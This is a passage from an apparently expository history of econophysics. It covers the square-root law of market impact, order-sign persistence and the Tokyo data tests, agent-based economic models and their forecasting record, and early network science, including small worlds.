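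### Why buying follows buying

The physicists' most original finding concerned the direction of orders. In 1995 the economists Bruno Biais, Pierre Hillion and Chester Spatt had noticed on the Paris exchange that buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and they listed order splitting among the possible reasons. In 2004 Bouchaud and three colleagues in Paris, and Lillo and Farmer with London data, found independently that this persistence decays extremely slowly. If each buy order counts as +1 and each sell order as −1, the correlation between orders ℓ trades apart falls as

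C(ℓ) ∝ ℓ^(−γ),

where γ was about 0.6 in London. Recent data on Apple shares gave 0.66, according to Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*. With an exponent of 0.5, the correlation at 10,000 trades is still a tenth of what it is at 100.

This raised a puzzle, since predictable orders that move prices should make prices predictable too, yet returns have almost no memory. Bouchaud's group proposed that the impact of each trade fades just fast enough to compensate, which requires it to fall as ℓ^(−β) after ℓ more trades, with β = (1 − γ)/2. If γ is 0.5, a tenth of a trade's impact remains after 10,000 more trades. Lillo and Farmer instead found that liquidity adjusts, so that an expected order moves the price less than a surprising one. Sato, Fujiwara and Kanazawa (2026) prove in *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox*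 that, under the square-root law, prices can behave like a random walk over long periods even when orders are predictable.

In 2005 Lillo, Szabolcs Mike and Farmer derived the slow decay from order splitting. Suppose that the number of child orders in a metaorder, L, has a power-law tail with exponent α between 1 and 2, so that metaorders of exactly length L occur with a frequency proportional to L^(−α−1). Long metaorders contain more child orders, so the chance that a randomly chosen order belongs to one of length L is proportional to

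L · L^(−α−1) = L^(−α).

Two orders ℓ trades apart can belong to the same metaorder only if it is longer than ℓ. Adding up the chances for all such lengths gives ℓ^(−(α−1)), so

γ = α − 1.

For example, an α of 1.5 implies a γ of 0.5. The simplest version assumes that one metaorder runs at a time, but the exponent stays the same when several overlap.

The explanation predicts how individual traders behave, which anonymous data can't test. In 2015 Bence Tóth, Lillo, Farmer and a colleague used the codes of London brokers to separate splitting from herding, in which traders copy one another, and found that splitting accounted for most of the persistence. In 2023 Sato and Kanazawa measured α and γ directly from Tokyo trading data. The predicted relation held well enough to estimate one exponent from the other, though the estimates were biased and had large errors. Few models in econophysics have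 passed such a direct test of their mechanism.

### The latent order book

Physicists most often explain the square-root law of price impact with a model that starts from the observation that the visible order book holds very little volume. In 2011 Tóth, Bouchaud and four colleagues suggested that most supply is latent, consisting of intentions to trade that traders have not yet placed as orders. As the price moves up and down, it uses up the intentions close to it, so few remain near the current price and more lie further away.

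If the latent supply at a distance x above the current price is proportional to x, say kx, then a buyer who pushes the price up by I uses

Q = ∫ kx dx, from 0 to I, which equals kI²/2.

So I = √(2Q/k). The square root appears because each further rise in price brings out more sellers than the last.

A more exact version of the model predicts that impact is linear for small orders and follows a square root only for larger ones. In 2019 Frédéric Bucci and colleagues found this crossover in American data, but at volumes about 300 times smaller than the theory predicts. To explain the gap, physicists had supposed that slow investors, who provide the latent supply, account for only about 1/300 of trading, but in Tokyo they account for roughly half. The model also predicts that impact depends on the speed of execution in the range where the law is usually measured, and the data don't show this.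 Bouchaud, who helped to develop the theory, concedes in his Risk.net column *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact* that the theory's mathematics seems to need "a complete overhaul" and that the approach may be wrong altogether.

### An economist and the Boston physicists

Xavier Gabaix, then an economist at MIT, worked with Parameswaran Gopikrishnan, Vasiliki Plerou and H. Eugene Stanley on a theory linking price impact to the cubic law of returns. They published it in *Nature* in 2003 and, with a fuller economic model, in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2006.

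The theory starts from the sizes of investment funds, which roughly follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1. A fund that buys Q shares pays an extra cost of about Q times the impact, or Q^(3/2) under the square-root law. If managers keep this cost to the same percentage of their assets, Q^(3/2) is proportional to fund size. Then

Pr(Q > x) ∝ 1/x^(3/2),

so order sizes have a tail exponent of 1.5. A return larger than r requires an order larger than a constant times r², and therefore

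Pr(return > r) ∝ (r²)^(−3/2) = r^(−3).

The 2006 paper also derived the square-root law of price impact by assuming that traders who supply liquidity want compensation for the risk of holding shares, much as Grinold and Kahn's dealer does. The full argument links three measured exponents through costs and incentives of a kind economists recognise.

Farmer and Lillo criticized the theory of Gabaix and the Boston group in *Quantitative Finance* in 2004. They found that the impact of single trades in London and New York grew more slowly than a square root, and that order sizes in the London book lacked the fat tail the theory required. With three colleagues, they also showed that large price changes in London owed little to large orders. Most happened when a market order of ordinary size used up the shares at the best price and the next price in the book was far away. Gabaix and the Boston group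 replied that their theory described metaorders, which investors split into many trades, so data on single trades could not refute it. The reply was reasonable, but it meant that testing the theory required data that neither side had for an entire market.

Farmer, Lillo and two colleagues offered their own theory, published in 2013. They assumed that prices are unpredictable and that the average price an investor pays for a metaorder equals the price after it ends. If the price rises as a square root during execution, the average paid is two thirds of the peak, so a third of the impact should then disappear. Their theory ties the impact exponent to the lengths of metaorders, whereas Gabaix and his co-authors tied it to their volumes:

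- Gabaix and colleagues: impact exponent = β − 1, where β is the tail exponent of metaorder volume.
- Farmer and colleagues: impact exponent = α − 1, where α is the tail exponent of the number of child orders.

Both give one half when the tail exponent is 1.5. But if tail exponents differ between shares, the impact exponent should differ as well.

### The Tokyo tests

Sato and Kanazawa, physicists at Kyoto University, could test this because the Tokyo exchange gave them every order from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes for the accounts that sent them. The codes changed in September 2015, so they treated the periods before and after as separate data sets. They kept only shares with more than 100,000 metaorders, which left 942 shares in the first period and 1,357 in the second, with about 100 million metaorders in all. Earlier studies had pooled different shares to get enough data,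 but Sato and Kanazawa fitted the exponent separately for each share and for each of 1,293 accounts with at least 10,000 metaorders.

The exponents clustered around one half for both shares and accounts. To estimate how much scatter chance would produce, Sato and Kanazawa built artificial data with the real execution times, randomly shuffled directions and an exponent of exactly one half. They concluded that the real exponents equalled one half within statistical error. α and β differed considerably from share to share, but the impact exponent did not vary with either of them, which contradicts the central prediction of both theories.

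This is the best evidence for universality in econophysics, because the data cover a whole market and left no room to choose which traders to include. The result depends, though, on defining a metaorder as any unbroken run of market orders in the same direction from one account on one day. A fund that buys for a week therefore counts as five metaorders, and a broker's account may combine several clients. The study also excluded metaorders that took less than a minute, and days when the exchange's emergency limits came into force.

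One part of the Gabaix theory could still hold despite these results. If price impact always grows as the square root of order volume, the tail exponent of returns is twice that of volume, so shares whose β ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 would have return exponents from 2.6 to 3.4. Later studies of returns found roughly this kind of variation. Farmer and Lillo's objection that gaps in the order book cause the largest price moves would still stand.

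Maitrier and colleagues used the Tokyo data to test whether the square-root law reflects traders' information. They scrambled the traders' identities, then joined orders that now appeared to come from the same trader. No one had planned these false metaorders, yet they followed the same law as real ones. The group concluded that the flow of orders causes impact mechanically, whether or not the traders are informed.

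They also traced the law to single child orders. Each one has an impact proportional to √q, where q is its size, and the impact then fades as the inverse square root of time. If time runs in child orders, the impact of N of them is about

√q (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≈ 2√q · √N = 2√Q,

since Q = Nq. The number of pieces drops out, so a trader gains little by cutting the order more finely.

### Is it only volatility?

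Some researchers still think the square-root law is an artefact. In 2019 Francesco Capponi and Rama Cont argued that larger orders take longer to execute, and that prices move further over longer periods whoever is trading. A well-informed trader could also produce a square root without moving the price. If his forecast is right on average, the price rises in proportion to the square root of the time he spends buying, and also to the square root of the total he buys.

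Execution speed helps to separate these ideas. Suppose two investors buy the same amount, but one takes ten times as long. If impact is only volatility, the slower order should coincide with a price move about 3.2 (√10) times as large. Models in which every trade's impact fades by a fixed rule that yields a square root predict that the slower order's move will be smaller by the same factor. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) reports roughly the same move for both orders, as the law requires.

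Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, accepts the square-root law but denies that it is anomalous. Put simply, he argues that every trade adds about the same amount to the variance of the price. An investor who makes 1% of the day's trades therefore accounts for about 1% of the day's variance, and his typical effect is √0.01, or a tenth, of the daily volatility. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, that is 0.2%, as in the earlier example. Bonart expects impact to become linear when traders have strong information, which would be consistent with Kyle's model.

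Bouchaud and colleagues object that the square-root law describes a price's average move in the investor's direction, which variance does not measure. A random walk's variance grows while its average move stays at zero. If the average move grows as a square root, the hundredth child order must also move the price less than the first, so traders would have to recognise, at least roughly, when a metaorder began. But orders are anonymous, and Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that, using only the direction of orders, it could take about a million trades to detect a metaorder that makes up 1% of trading.

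Bonart anticipates this objection, arguing that nobody needs to identify anyone because competing traders remove any predictable pattern a persistent strategy leaves. On one reading of his theory, an isolated metaorder should not follow the law of price impact. Bouchaud and colleagues say their firm's data seem to contradict this, but they are still checking, and outsiders can't see the data.

They prefer an argument about volume. Suppose that M equal metaorders make up a day's trading, with independent directions, and that impact grows as the power δ of size. Each one moves the price by Yσ/M^δ, so together they produce a variance of

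M · Y²σ²/M^(2δ) = Y²σ² M^(1−2δ).

Metaorders contribute the same share of the daily variance, however many there are, only if the impact exponent δ is one half. This calculation assumes that metaorders account for a fixed share of volatility, which is what most needs explaining. In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulate an order book calibrated to the Tokyo market and conclude that the law needs both conditions.

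### How far the work was accepted

Physicists often present this research as the most accepted part of econophysics, and the best evidence for that is its use by trading firms. Sato and Kanazawa write that institutional investors use the formula to estimate their costs, and Bouchaud, in his column, calls the law "widely accepted by practitioners". Bouchaud chairs a trading firm, so he is well placed to know but is also an interested party, and neither source includes a survey. In the trade press, Global Trading's *Four market microstructure papers you might have missed* lists the Tokyo study among the most influential recent papers in the field.

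Firms have a strong reason to get the impact formula right, because a trader who assumes linear impact when it follows a square root underestimates the cost of small trades and so trades too much on weak signals. But firms like BARRA were already using the square root, so its popularity there is little evidence of what they think of physicists. The physicists' clearer contribution to practice is their work on how impact decays. Jim Gatheral, a former head of quantitative research at Merrill Lynch, built on it in a 2010 paper about which combinations of impact and decay rule out price manipulation.

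The work was also published outside physics. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo wrote a long chapter for the *Handbook of Financial Markets* in 2009, and in 2020 *Mathematical Finance* published Paul Jusselin and Mathieu Rosenbaum's derivation of power-law impact from the absence of arbitrage. Much of the rest appeared in physics journals or in *Quantitative Finance*, which is open to physicists. The 2006 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* had the best placement in economics, but its central prediction failed in Tokyo.

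Academic finance has accepted the concave curve more readily than the physicists' explanation of it. In 2016 Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva published a theory of trading costs in *Econometrica* and tested it on several hundred thousand orders from investors who were moving money between fund managers. A square-root curve fitted better overall than a straight line, but the straight line did better for the largest orders in heavily traded shares. They later used the linear version to analyse stock-market crashes. At the investment firm AQR, Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and the Yale economist Tobias Moskowitz included a square-root term in a 2018 study of the firm's own trading costs. But Kyle's lambda remains a standard measure of liquidity in finance research, and most economic theory still explains impact by the information that trades reveal.

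Of the work covered so far, the cleaning of share correlations comes closest to research on price impact in practical use, and statisticians had a large part in that too. Research on price impact has the stronger claim in one respect, because economists and physicists tested each other's theories on the same data. Yet Sato and Kanazawa, who ran the most thorough of these tests, work in a physics department.

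## Agent-based models in economics

Agent-based models simulate many actors who follow rules and interact, without assuming that the economy reaches an equilibrium. In *Econophysics*, Bouchaud calls it "a safe bet" that these models will become common ground for economists and physicists.

Much of this work goes back to the economics programme that the Santa Fe Institute set up after its 1987 meeting of physicists and economists. Its first director was Brian Arthur, who had trained in engineering and operations research before turning to economics. Leading journals had been rejecting his most important paper for years.

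### Increasing returns

Arthur studied competition between technologies that improve as more people use them. Economists usually assume the opposite, that each further use of a resource yields less. In *Increasing Returns*, he gives the example of hydroelectricity in Norway, which gets more expensive once power companies have used the good sites, so it shares the market with oil. When technologies improve with use, however, the one in the lead tends to extend its lead.

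The model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, has two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. Buyers of type R prefer A for its own sake, and buyers of type S prefer B. An R buyer gets

a + r·n_A from choosing A, and b + r·n_B from choosing B,

where a is larger than b, r is the benefit of each earlier adopter, and n_A and n_B count the adopters so far. An R buyer therefore gives up A as soon as

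n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

Suppose a is 10, b is 8 and r is 0.1, and that S buyers have the reverse preferences. While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, all buyers choose the one they naturally prefer, so the lead goes up or down by one at random. Eventually the lead passes 20, and from then on everybody chooses the leader. With these numbers this takes about 440 purchases on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win. Even someone who knew every buyer's preferences couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which the buyers arrived.

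The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers are alike. A yields 10 to its first adopter and one more for every ten adopters after that, while B yields 4 to its first adopter and three more for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 30 adoptions B would have yielded as much as A, and after 100 it would have yielded 34 against A's 20, but no single buyer gains by being the first to switch. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such a lock-in, and that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make it worse.

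He had already made the argument in 1983 in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper of IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. The *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* were among the journals that rejected it before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. According to IIASA, publication took six years and 14 rewrites because the paper challenged economic orthodoxy. In *The outsider to the narrow-minded profession*, Collins quotes an account in which Arthur told two economists he admired that he was working on increasing returns. One answered that "we know increasing returns don't exist", and the other joked that if they did, economists would have to outlaw them.

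Orthodoxy can't be the whole explanation, because economists were publishing on increasing returns throughout this period. In *An Increasing Returns Chronology*, Paul Krugman lists several theorists who modelled competition under increasing returns between 1975 and 1978, and he published his own trade theory based on increasing returns in 1979. In 1985 the *American Economic Review* printed Paul David's history of the QWERTY keyboard as a case of lock-in, and Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's model of products that gain value as others adopt them. Kenneth Arrow defended Arthur against Krugman in 1998, pointing out that Arthur had never claimed to have invented increasing returns. Arthur's contribution was to show how chance events determine which of several possible outcomes occurs.

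Journals also often rejected papers by economists who weren't outsiders. Gans and Shepherd (1994) list Arthur's paper among the rejected classics, along with George Akerlof's on the market for used cars, two by Gary Becker, and the Black-Scholes paper on option prices. The list can't show whether outsiders did worse, because it leaves out papers that were never published. After 1989 economists argued mainly about Arthur's evidence. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the claim that the QWERTY keyboard, which had been the favourite example of a market locked into a mistake, was inferior to its rivals.

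### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

Arthur could solve his model of technologies with pencil and paper, but he needed a computer for his next project, a simulated stock market whose traders had to work out for themselves how to forecast prices. He built it with John Holland, the physicist Richard Palmer, the economist Blake LeBaron and Paul Tayler.

The market has 25 traders. In each period they divide their money between a safe asset that pays 10% and a share whose dividend fluctuates. A period goes as follows:

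1. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules. Every rule has a condition, such as "the price is above its average over the last five periods", and a formula that forecasts the next price plus dividend from the current price plus dividend.
2. The trader finds the rules whose conditions hold at the moment and uses the one that has been most accurate.
3. The trader works out how many shares to hold. The number is (forecast − 1.1 × price) divided by a term that grows with the trader's dislike of risk and the past errors of the rule.
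4. The price moves to the level at which traders want exactly the number of shares that exist, one per trader.
5. The next dividend and price arrive, and each trader updates the accuracy scores of the rules that applied.
6. Every so often, a genetic algorithm like the one in Packard's experiment replaces the trader's 20 worst rules with mutated or recombined copies of better ones.

Suppose there are only two traders, who forecast 114 and 110, and the risk term is 2. At a price of 100, the first wants (114 − 110)/2 = 2 shares and the second wants none, so the first buys both available shares. At a lower price, both would want more shares, and the price would rise.

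The designers knew that if the traders in this market were identical and perfectly rational, the price would depend only on the dividend, rising by about 6.3 for every extra unit, and nobody would look at past prices. They wanted to see whether traders who started with random rules would end up behaving the same way.

The results depended on how often the traders revised their rules. When the genetic algorithm revised them about once every 1,000 periods, the traders' forecasts settled close to the rational ones, and conditions based on past prices mostly fell out of use. When it revised them about once every 250 periods, traders kept using those conditions. Prices went through bubbles and crashes, calm and volatile periods alternated, and trading was heavier. Returns had fatter tails than a normal distribution, though much less fat than those of real daily returns. The designers argued that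 a trend-following rule fails when only one trader uses it but succeeds when enough others follow trends too, because their buying creates the trend.

This result appealed to both sides because rational expectations appeared in the model as one possible outcome of learning and the turbulence of real markets as another, without any change in the traders' motives. But Norman Ehrentreich reported in 2002 that the genetic algorithm's mutation step tended to add conditions to rules whether or not they were useful, and more frequent revision meant more mutation. After he corrected this flaw, the traders learned to ignore the conditions at either learning speed. The price series still differed between slow and fast learning, so the correction undermined the finding about technical trading but not the existence of two regimes.

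### Why economists doubted simulations

In 2005 the economists Leombruni and Richiardi published *Why are economists sceptical about agent-based simulations?* in the physics journal *Physica A*. They counted only eight articles that used agent-based models among the 26,698 that the 20 leading economics journals had published since the first Santa Fe volume on economics in 1988.

Economists accepted computers, which they use to solve their own models numerically, and they admired Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which families who would tolerate a mixed neighbourhood still end up in separate ones. Schelling's model is simple enough that anyone can run it with buttons on a sheet of paper and see why it works. The artificial stock market has 2,500 rules that change as it runs, so its results are harder to explain.

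Richiardi (2004), in *The promises and perils of Agent-Based Computational Economics*, discusses the complaint that simulations "do not prove anything". He uses supply and demand to explain it. Suppose demand falls with the price p and rises with buyers' income Z, and supply rises with the price and with some other condition W, such as the weather:

demand = d₀ − d₁p + d₂Z, and supply = s₀ + s₁p + s₂W.

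Setting the two equal gives

p = (d₀ − s₀ + d₂Z − s₂W) / (d₁ + s₁).

This formula shows how much the price rises with income for every possible value of the other parameters. A simulation of the same market gives one price per run and leaves the formula unknown.

Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, reply that every run is a small theorem, proving that agents who start in a certain state and follow certain rules will arrive at a certain result. Richiardi had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He thought a theorem linking one set of inputs to one output was hardly useful, because it doesn't show what happens when the inputs change. He proposed running the simulation many times with different inputs and fitting a regression to the results. The fitted equation only approximates the true formula, but an analyst can check it at any point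 in the relevant range by running the simulation again. This works well with a few inputs, but with dozens there are too many combinations to cover.

A more damaging objection is that agent-based models have too many free parameters. A modeller who drops the assumption that people optimise has to replace it with another rule of behaviour, and there are endless rules to choose from. The economist Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980. With enough adjustable rules, a model can reproduce almost any pattern, so reproducing fat tails or bubbles is weak evidence that its rules are right. Poledna, Miess and colleagues call this perhaps the most important criticism of the method in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), and they designed their own model to address it.

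Estimation was weak for a related reason. For most economic models, a researcher can calculate how probable the observed data are under given parameter values and choose the values that make the data most probable. For a simulation this probability usually has no formula, so many modellers adjusted the parameters by hand until the output looked right. Richiardi suggested fitting the same regression to real and simulated data, then choosing the parameters that bring the two sets of coefficients closest together. Econometricians had developed methods of this type in the early 1990s. Modellers have since used them, and some now train neural networks to do the matching, so the objection applies more to the early literature than to recent work.

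Economists also had no common agent-based model to compare results with. Two macroeconomists who disagree can usually start from the same textbook model and find the assumption they disagree on, whereas two simulations may differ in many ways at once. Richiardi accepted that the method's freedom made models harder to compare and their quality more uneven. Helbing and Balietti (2010) likewise wrote in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* that alternatives to mainstream economics in general succeed more slowly because they are so varied and there is no agreement on which is the most promising.

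The objection that matters most to policy makers comes from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Late in 2005 Germany's new government announced that value-added tax would rise from 16% to 19% in January 2007, and many households bought cars and furniture in 2006 to avoid the increase. Agents with fixed rules would have kept spending as before, because nothing they could observe had changed yet. In Poledna and colleagues' model, for example, households devote a fixed 94% of their income to consumption and form expectations from past data.

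Defenders of agent-based models can answer that real people also foresee policy badly, and that the standard models contain rules of thumb too. Many standard models assume that firms that can't choose a new price raise the old one automatically with past inflation, a habit that firms might well drop under a different policy. Still, people in standard models can react to an announcement, and a model in which they can't is a poor guide to announced changes.

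*Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022), a sceptical post on Economist Writing Every Day, adds an explanation that has little to do with these faults. Writing a theory as a program forces the theorist to state it exactly, so critics have to address the theory itself and not what its inventor might have meant. This helps in fields that argue in words, but economists already had that advantage from mathematics. Axtell and Farmer's figures show how firmly economists were committed to mathematics. The January issue of the *American Economic Review* contained four theorems, lemmas and similar formal statements in 1966, 18 in 1986 and 45 in 2016. The post also blames agent-based modeling for having too many "thought leaders" and not enough science.

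### After the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis drew new attention to agent-based modelling. Central banks relied on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which optimising households and firms respond to random shocks and the economy then gradually returns to its long-run path. In a 2010 speech, Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, said that in the crisis "we felt abandoned by conventional tools", and he named agent-based modelling among the approaches that deserved attention. The year before, Doyne Farmer and the economist Duncan Foley had argued in *Nature* that the economy needed such models. They thought useful forecasts might be possible in principle, but compared the work involved to climate modelling.

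Bouchaud reports Lucas's defence that economists failed to predict the crisis because economic theory predicts that such events can't be predicted. This is a fair point about the date of a crash, since traders who knew the date would sell at once. But it doesn't excuse a model that can't explain a crisis once it has started, which was Trichet's complaint.

Many macroeconomists responded partly by adding banks and borrowing limits to their own models. Poledna and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Marco Del Negro and others, who found that these additions improved forecasts in periods of financial distress but not in calm ones. Researchers have seldom forecast with the newer models that include many different households.

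Central banks have used agent-based models mainly to study single markets. In 2016 Farmer and several Bank of England economists published a model of the British housing market with renters, owner-occupiers and buy-to-let landlords. In the model, a larger buy-to-let sector increased the swings in house prices, and a limit on the share of mortgages that were large relative to income reduced them. Regulators had introduced such a limit in 2014, so the model helped analyse an existing policy. Hungary's central bank later built a housing model that represents all the country's roughly four million households.

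The Bank of Canada went further and supported a model of the whole economy. Cars Hommes, one of the creators of the Austrian model described below, worked there, and he and bank staff published a Canadian version in 2022. In a related working paper, Hommes and Poledna state that the views are their own, not the bank's. This disclaimer is standard, but it is also accurate, because central-bank researchers study these models while the banks' official forecasts still come mostly from conventional models and staff judgement.

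### A forecasting contest

Until recently, nearly all agent-based models of whole economies aimed to reproduce stylized facts, such as booms, crashes or unequal wealth. Forecasting is a harder test, because a modeller can't adjust the rules to fit data that don't exist yet. Poledna and colleagues ran the first prominent forecasting test, on the Austrian economy.

Their model has 62 industries and one agent for each of Austria's 8.9 million people. To limit the freedom critics complained about, they took most parameters directly from regulations or official statistics, such as tables of what each industry buys from the others. Agents forecast output and inflation with a simple rule that predicts the next value from the last one, and they re-estimate it as data arrive. Exports, imports and government spending are set outside the model by similar rules.

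The group set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each starting point, and averaged the results. They compared the forecasts with those of four rivals:

- An autoregression (AR), which predicts a quantity from its own last value.
- A vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of eight quantities from the last values of all eight.
- An error-correction model (VECM), which adds the assumption that some of those quantities move together in the long run.
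- A DSGE model of Austria and the euro area.

The figures below, worked out from the group's results, give the typical error of each model's forecast of GDP, in per cent.

| Quarters ahead | AR | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

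Poledna and colleagues are right that their agent-based model can compete with standard ones. Three years ahead, its error was 49% smaller than the VAR's. But the VAR was easy to beat, because it had to estimate nine parameters in each equation from as few as 53 quarters of data. The agent-based model was slightly worse than the plain autoregression, which uses only past GDP, at every horizon longer than one quarter. The error-correction model had the smallest GDP error at every horizon, but its inflation forecasts were worse than the agent-based model's at every horizon too.

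Few of these differences were statistically significant. Even the 49% improvement had a p-value of 0.50, so it could easily be due to chance. Ten years of data contain only about three separate three-year periods, which makes long forecasts very hard to judge. The DSGE model forecast household consumption better than the agent-based model did. After three years, its error was 49% below the autoregression's, compared with 20% for the agent-based model, but that gap could also be due to chance. The DSGE model forecast interest rates much worse than the autoregression did, and that difference was significant.

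The close match with the autoregression may arise because the agents form their expectations with autoregressions, which also determine the model's exports and imports. Much of the forecast may therefore come from those rules and little from the interactions between agents. The inflation forecasts are consistent with this, since their errors stayed within 1.5% of the autoregression's at every horizon. The group also used the final, revised statistics. Austria's tables of trade between industries take four or five years to appear, so no forecaster could have run the model this way at the time.

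However, the result removed an important argument of the critics, that a model with millions of agents and hundreds of parameters would have too much freedom and forecast wildly. The model also gives details that an autoregression can't, such as how closing restaurants affects their suppliers. In May 2020 a group that included Farmer used a simpler model, in which the agents were whole industries, to predict that the first lockdown would cut British output by 21.5% in the second quarter. The first official estimate was 22.1%. One accurate forecast could be luck, but the group published it before the outcome was known.

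### How far acceptance has gone

Researchers have since reported more than parity. Wiese and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended the Austrian model with housing markets and more realistic households, and fitted it to the 38 OECD countries. They reported that it beat both the original model and an autoregression by a highly significant margin. Testing many countries helps with the shortage of data, but recessions tend to hit them together, so the 38 tests aren't fully independent. Macrocosm, a company that Farmer co-founded, is among the institutions behind the model, so a test by forecasters with no stake in it would carry more weight.

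In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) report that their model of the euro area outperforms benchmarks and predicts the start of the 2008 recession without any outside shock. They argue that DSGE models miss crises because solving them usually requires treating the economy as nearly linear around a steady state, which removes the feedback that turns a downturn into a collapse. The argument is plausible, but they built their model years after the crisis and knew what it had to explain. To show that it can foresee crises, they would need to report how often it predicts crises that don't happen and publish forecasts of future ones.

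The clearest sign of acceptance is Axtell and Farmer's 91-page survey in the March 2025 issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the American Economic Association's review journal. Its editors chose a physicist and a computational social scientist to explain the method to economists. Axtell and Farmer present agent-based models as a complement to conventional ones "with a few caveats", and expect evidence to decide between the two where they compete. They concede that there isn't much evidence yet, writing that the time has come to "begin accumulating such evidence". They also list forecasting and the lack of shared community models among the unsolved problems.

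The survey also overlooked one of the field's best-known models of the whole economy, an easy omission in a literature without a shared starting point. In a published *Corrigendum*, Axtell and Farmer add the 2010 paper by Giovanni Dosi, Giorgio Fagiolo and Andrea Roventini, which they call seminal. In its model, firms innovate and sell to consumers whose spending rises and falls, and the simulated economy can produce growth, business cycles and crises together.

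Publication in economics journals has become easier. Poledna and colleagues' paper appeared in the *European Economic Review* and the euro-area study in *Economic Modelling*, though neither is among the few journals that most influence economists' careers. Forecasting institutes are also interested. *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, slides for a February 2026 talk at the Austrian institute WIFO, makes the same modest claim as the Austrian study, that such models "can compete" with others.

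## Physicists' network science and social network analysis

A network is a set of nodes, such as people or web pages, joined by links. When physicists took up social networks in the late 1990s, sociologists had been mapping them since the 1930s and analysing them mathematically since about 1950. The physicists therefore could not complain that sociologists had neglected network analysis, as agent-based modellers could complain that economists had neglected their method. Two short papers launched what their admirers called the "new science of networks", though earlier researchers had anticipated much of both.

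### Small worlds

In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, applied mathematicians at Cornell University, published a model in *Nature* that addressed an old puzzle. Short chains of acquaintances seem to connect almost everybody, even though most people's friends know one another, which should keep social circles apart. The model uses two measures. The average path length L is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient C is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes.

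Put 12 people in a circle and let each know the nearest two on either side. Anyone's four friends form six pairs, and three of those pairs know each other, so C = 3/6 = 0.5. Each person can reach four others in one step, four more in two steps and the last three in three steps, so

L = (4×1 + 4×2 + 3×3)/11 ≈ 1.9.

When people arranged in a circle know only their nearest neighbours, the average path between them gets longer as the circle grows. If 1,000 people each know their ten nearest neighbours, the clustering coefficient C is 0.67 and the average path length L is about 50. If the same 5,000 links join people at random, L drops to about 3, but C drops to 0.01. Watts and Strogatz studied the range in between by giving each link a probability p of having one end moved to a random person. At p = 0.01, about 50 links move. C falls by only about 3%, but L falls by more than three quarters,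 because each shortcut also shortens paths for the neighbours of the two people it joins.

Watts and Strogatz then found the same combination of short paths and high clustering among film actors, in the power grid of the western United States and in the nerve cells of a worm. Actors were linked if they had appeared in the same film, and were 3.65 steps apart on average, compared with 2.99 in a random network of the same size. Their clustering coefficient was 0.79, compared with 0.00027 in the random network. In simulations, a few shortcuts also made epidemics spread much faster. On a network with shortcuts, a simple majority rule could beat every known rule for the majority task that Packard and Mitchell had set their cellular automata.

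### Who knew it already

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the mathematician Manfred Kochen had worked on this puzzle in a manuscript that circulated from 1958 but was not published until 1978, in the first issue of the journal *Social Networks*. If each American knew 1,000 people and no two circles of acquaintances overlapped, everyone would have a million friends of friends, and one more step would cover the whole country. Real circles do overlap, and Pool and Kochen could not work out how much longer this made the chains.

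The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried an experiment instead. In the version he published with Jeffrey Travers in 1969, 296 people in Nebraska and Boston had to get a document to a particular stockbroker by passing it only to people they knew personally. The 64 documents that arrived had gone through about five intermediaries on average. Long chains are more likely to break, so the true average may be higher.

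Anatol Rapoport, from Rashevsky's group in Chicago, came closest to the mathematics. In 1951 he and Ray Solomonoff studied networks with random links in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*. If each person has a links on average, the share S of a large population that a rumour can eventually reach satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−aS).

The only solution is zero when a is 1 or less, but S is about 80% when a is 2. This is a phase transition, and mathematicians usually credit it to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, who studied it around 1960. Rapoport then added "biases", such as the tendency of people with a common friend to become friends. In 1961 he and William Horvath had about 850 pupils at a Michigan school name their eight best friends in order. Chains that followed the first and second choices reached fewer pupils than chains that followed the seventh and eighth. The sociologist Mark Granovetter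 used this result in his 1973 argument for the "strength of weak ties", which holds that acquaintances connect people to distant circles better than close friends do.

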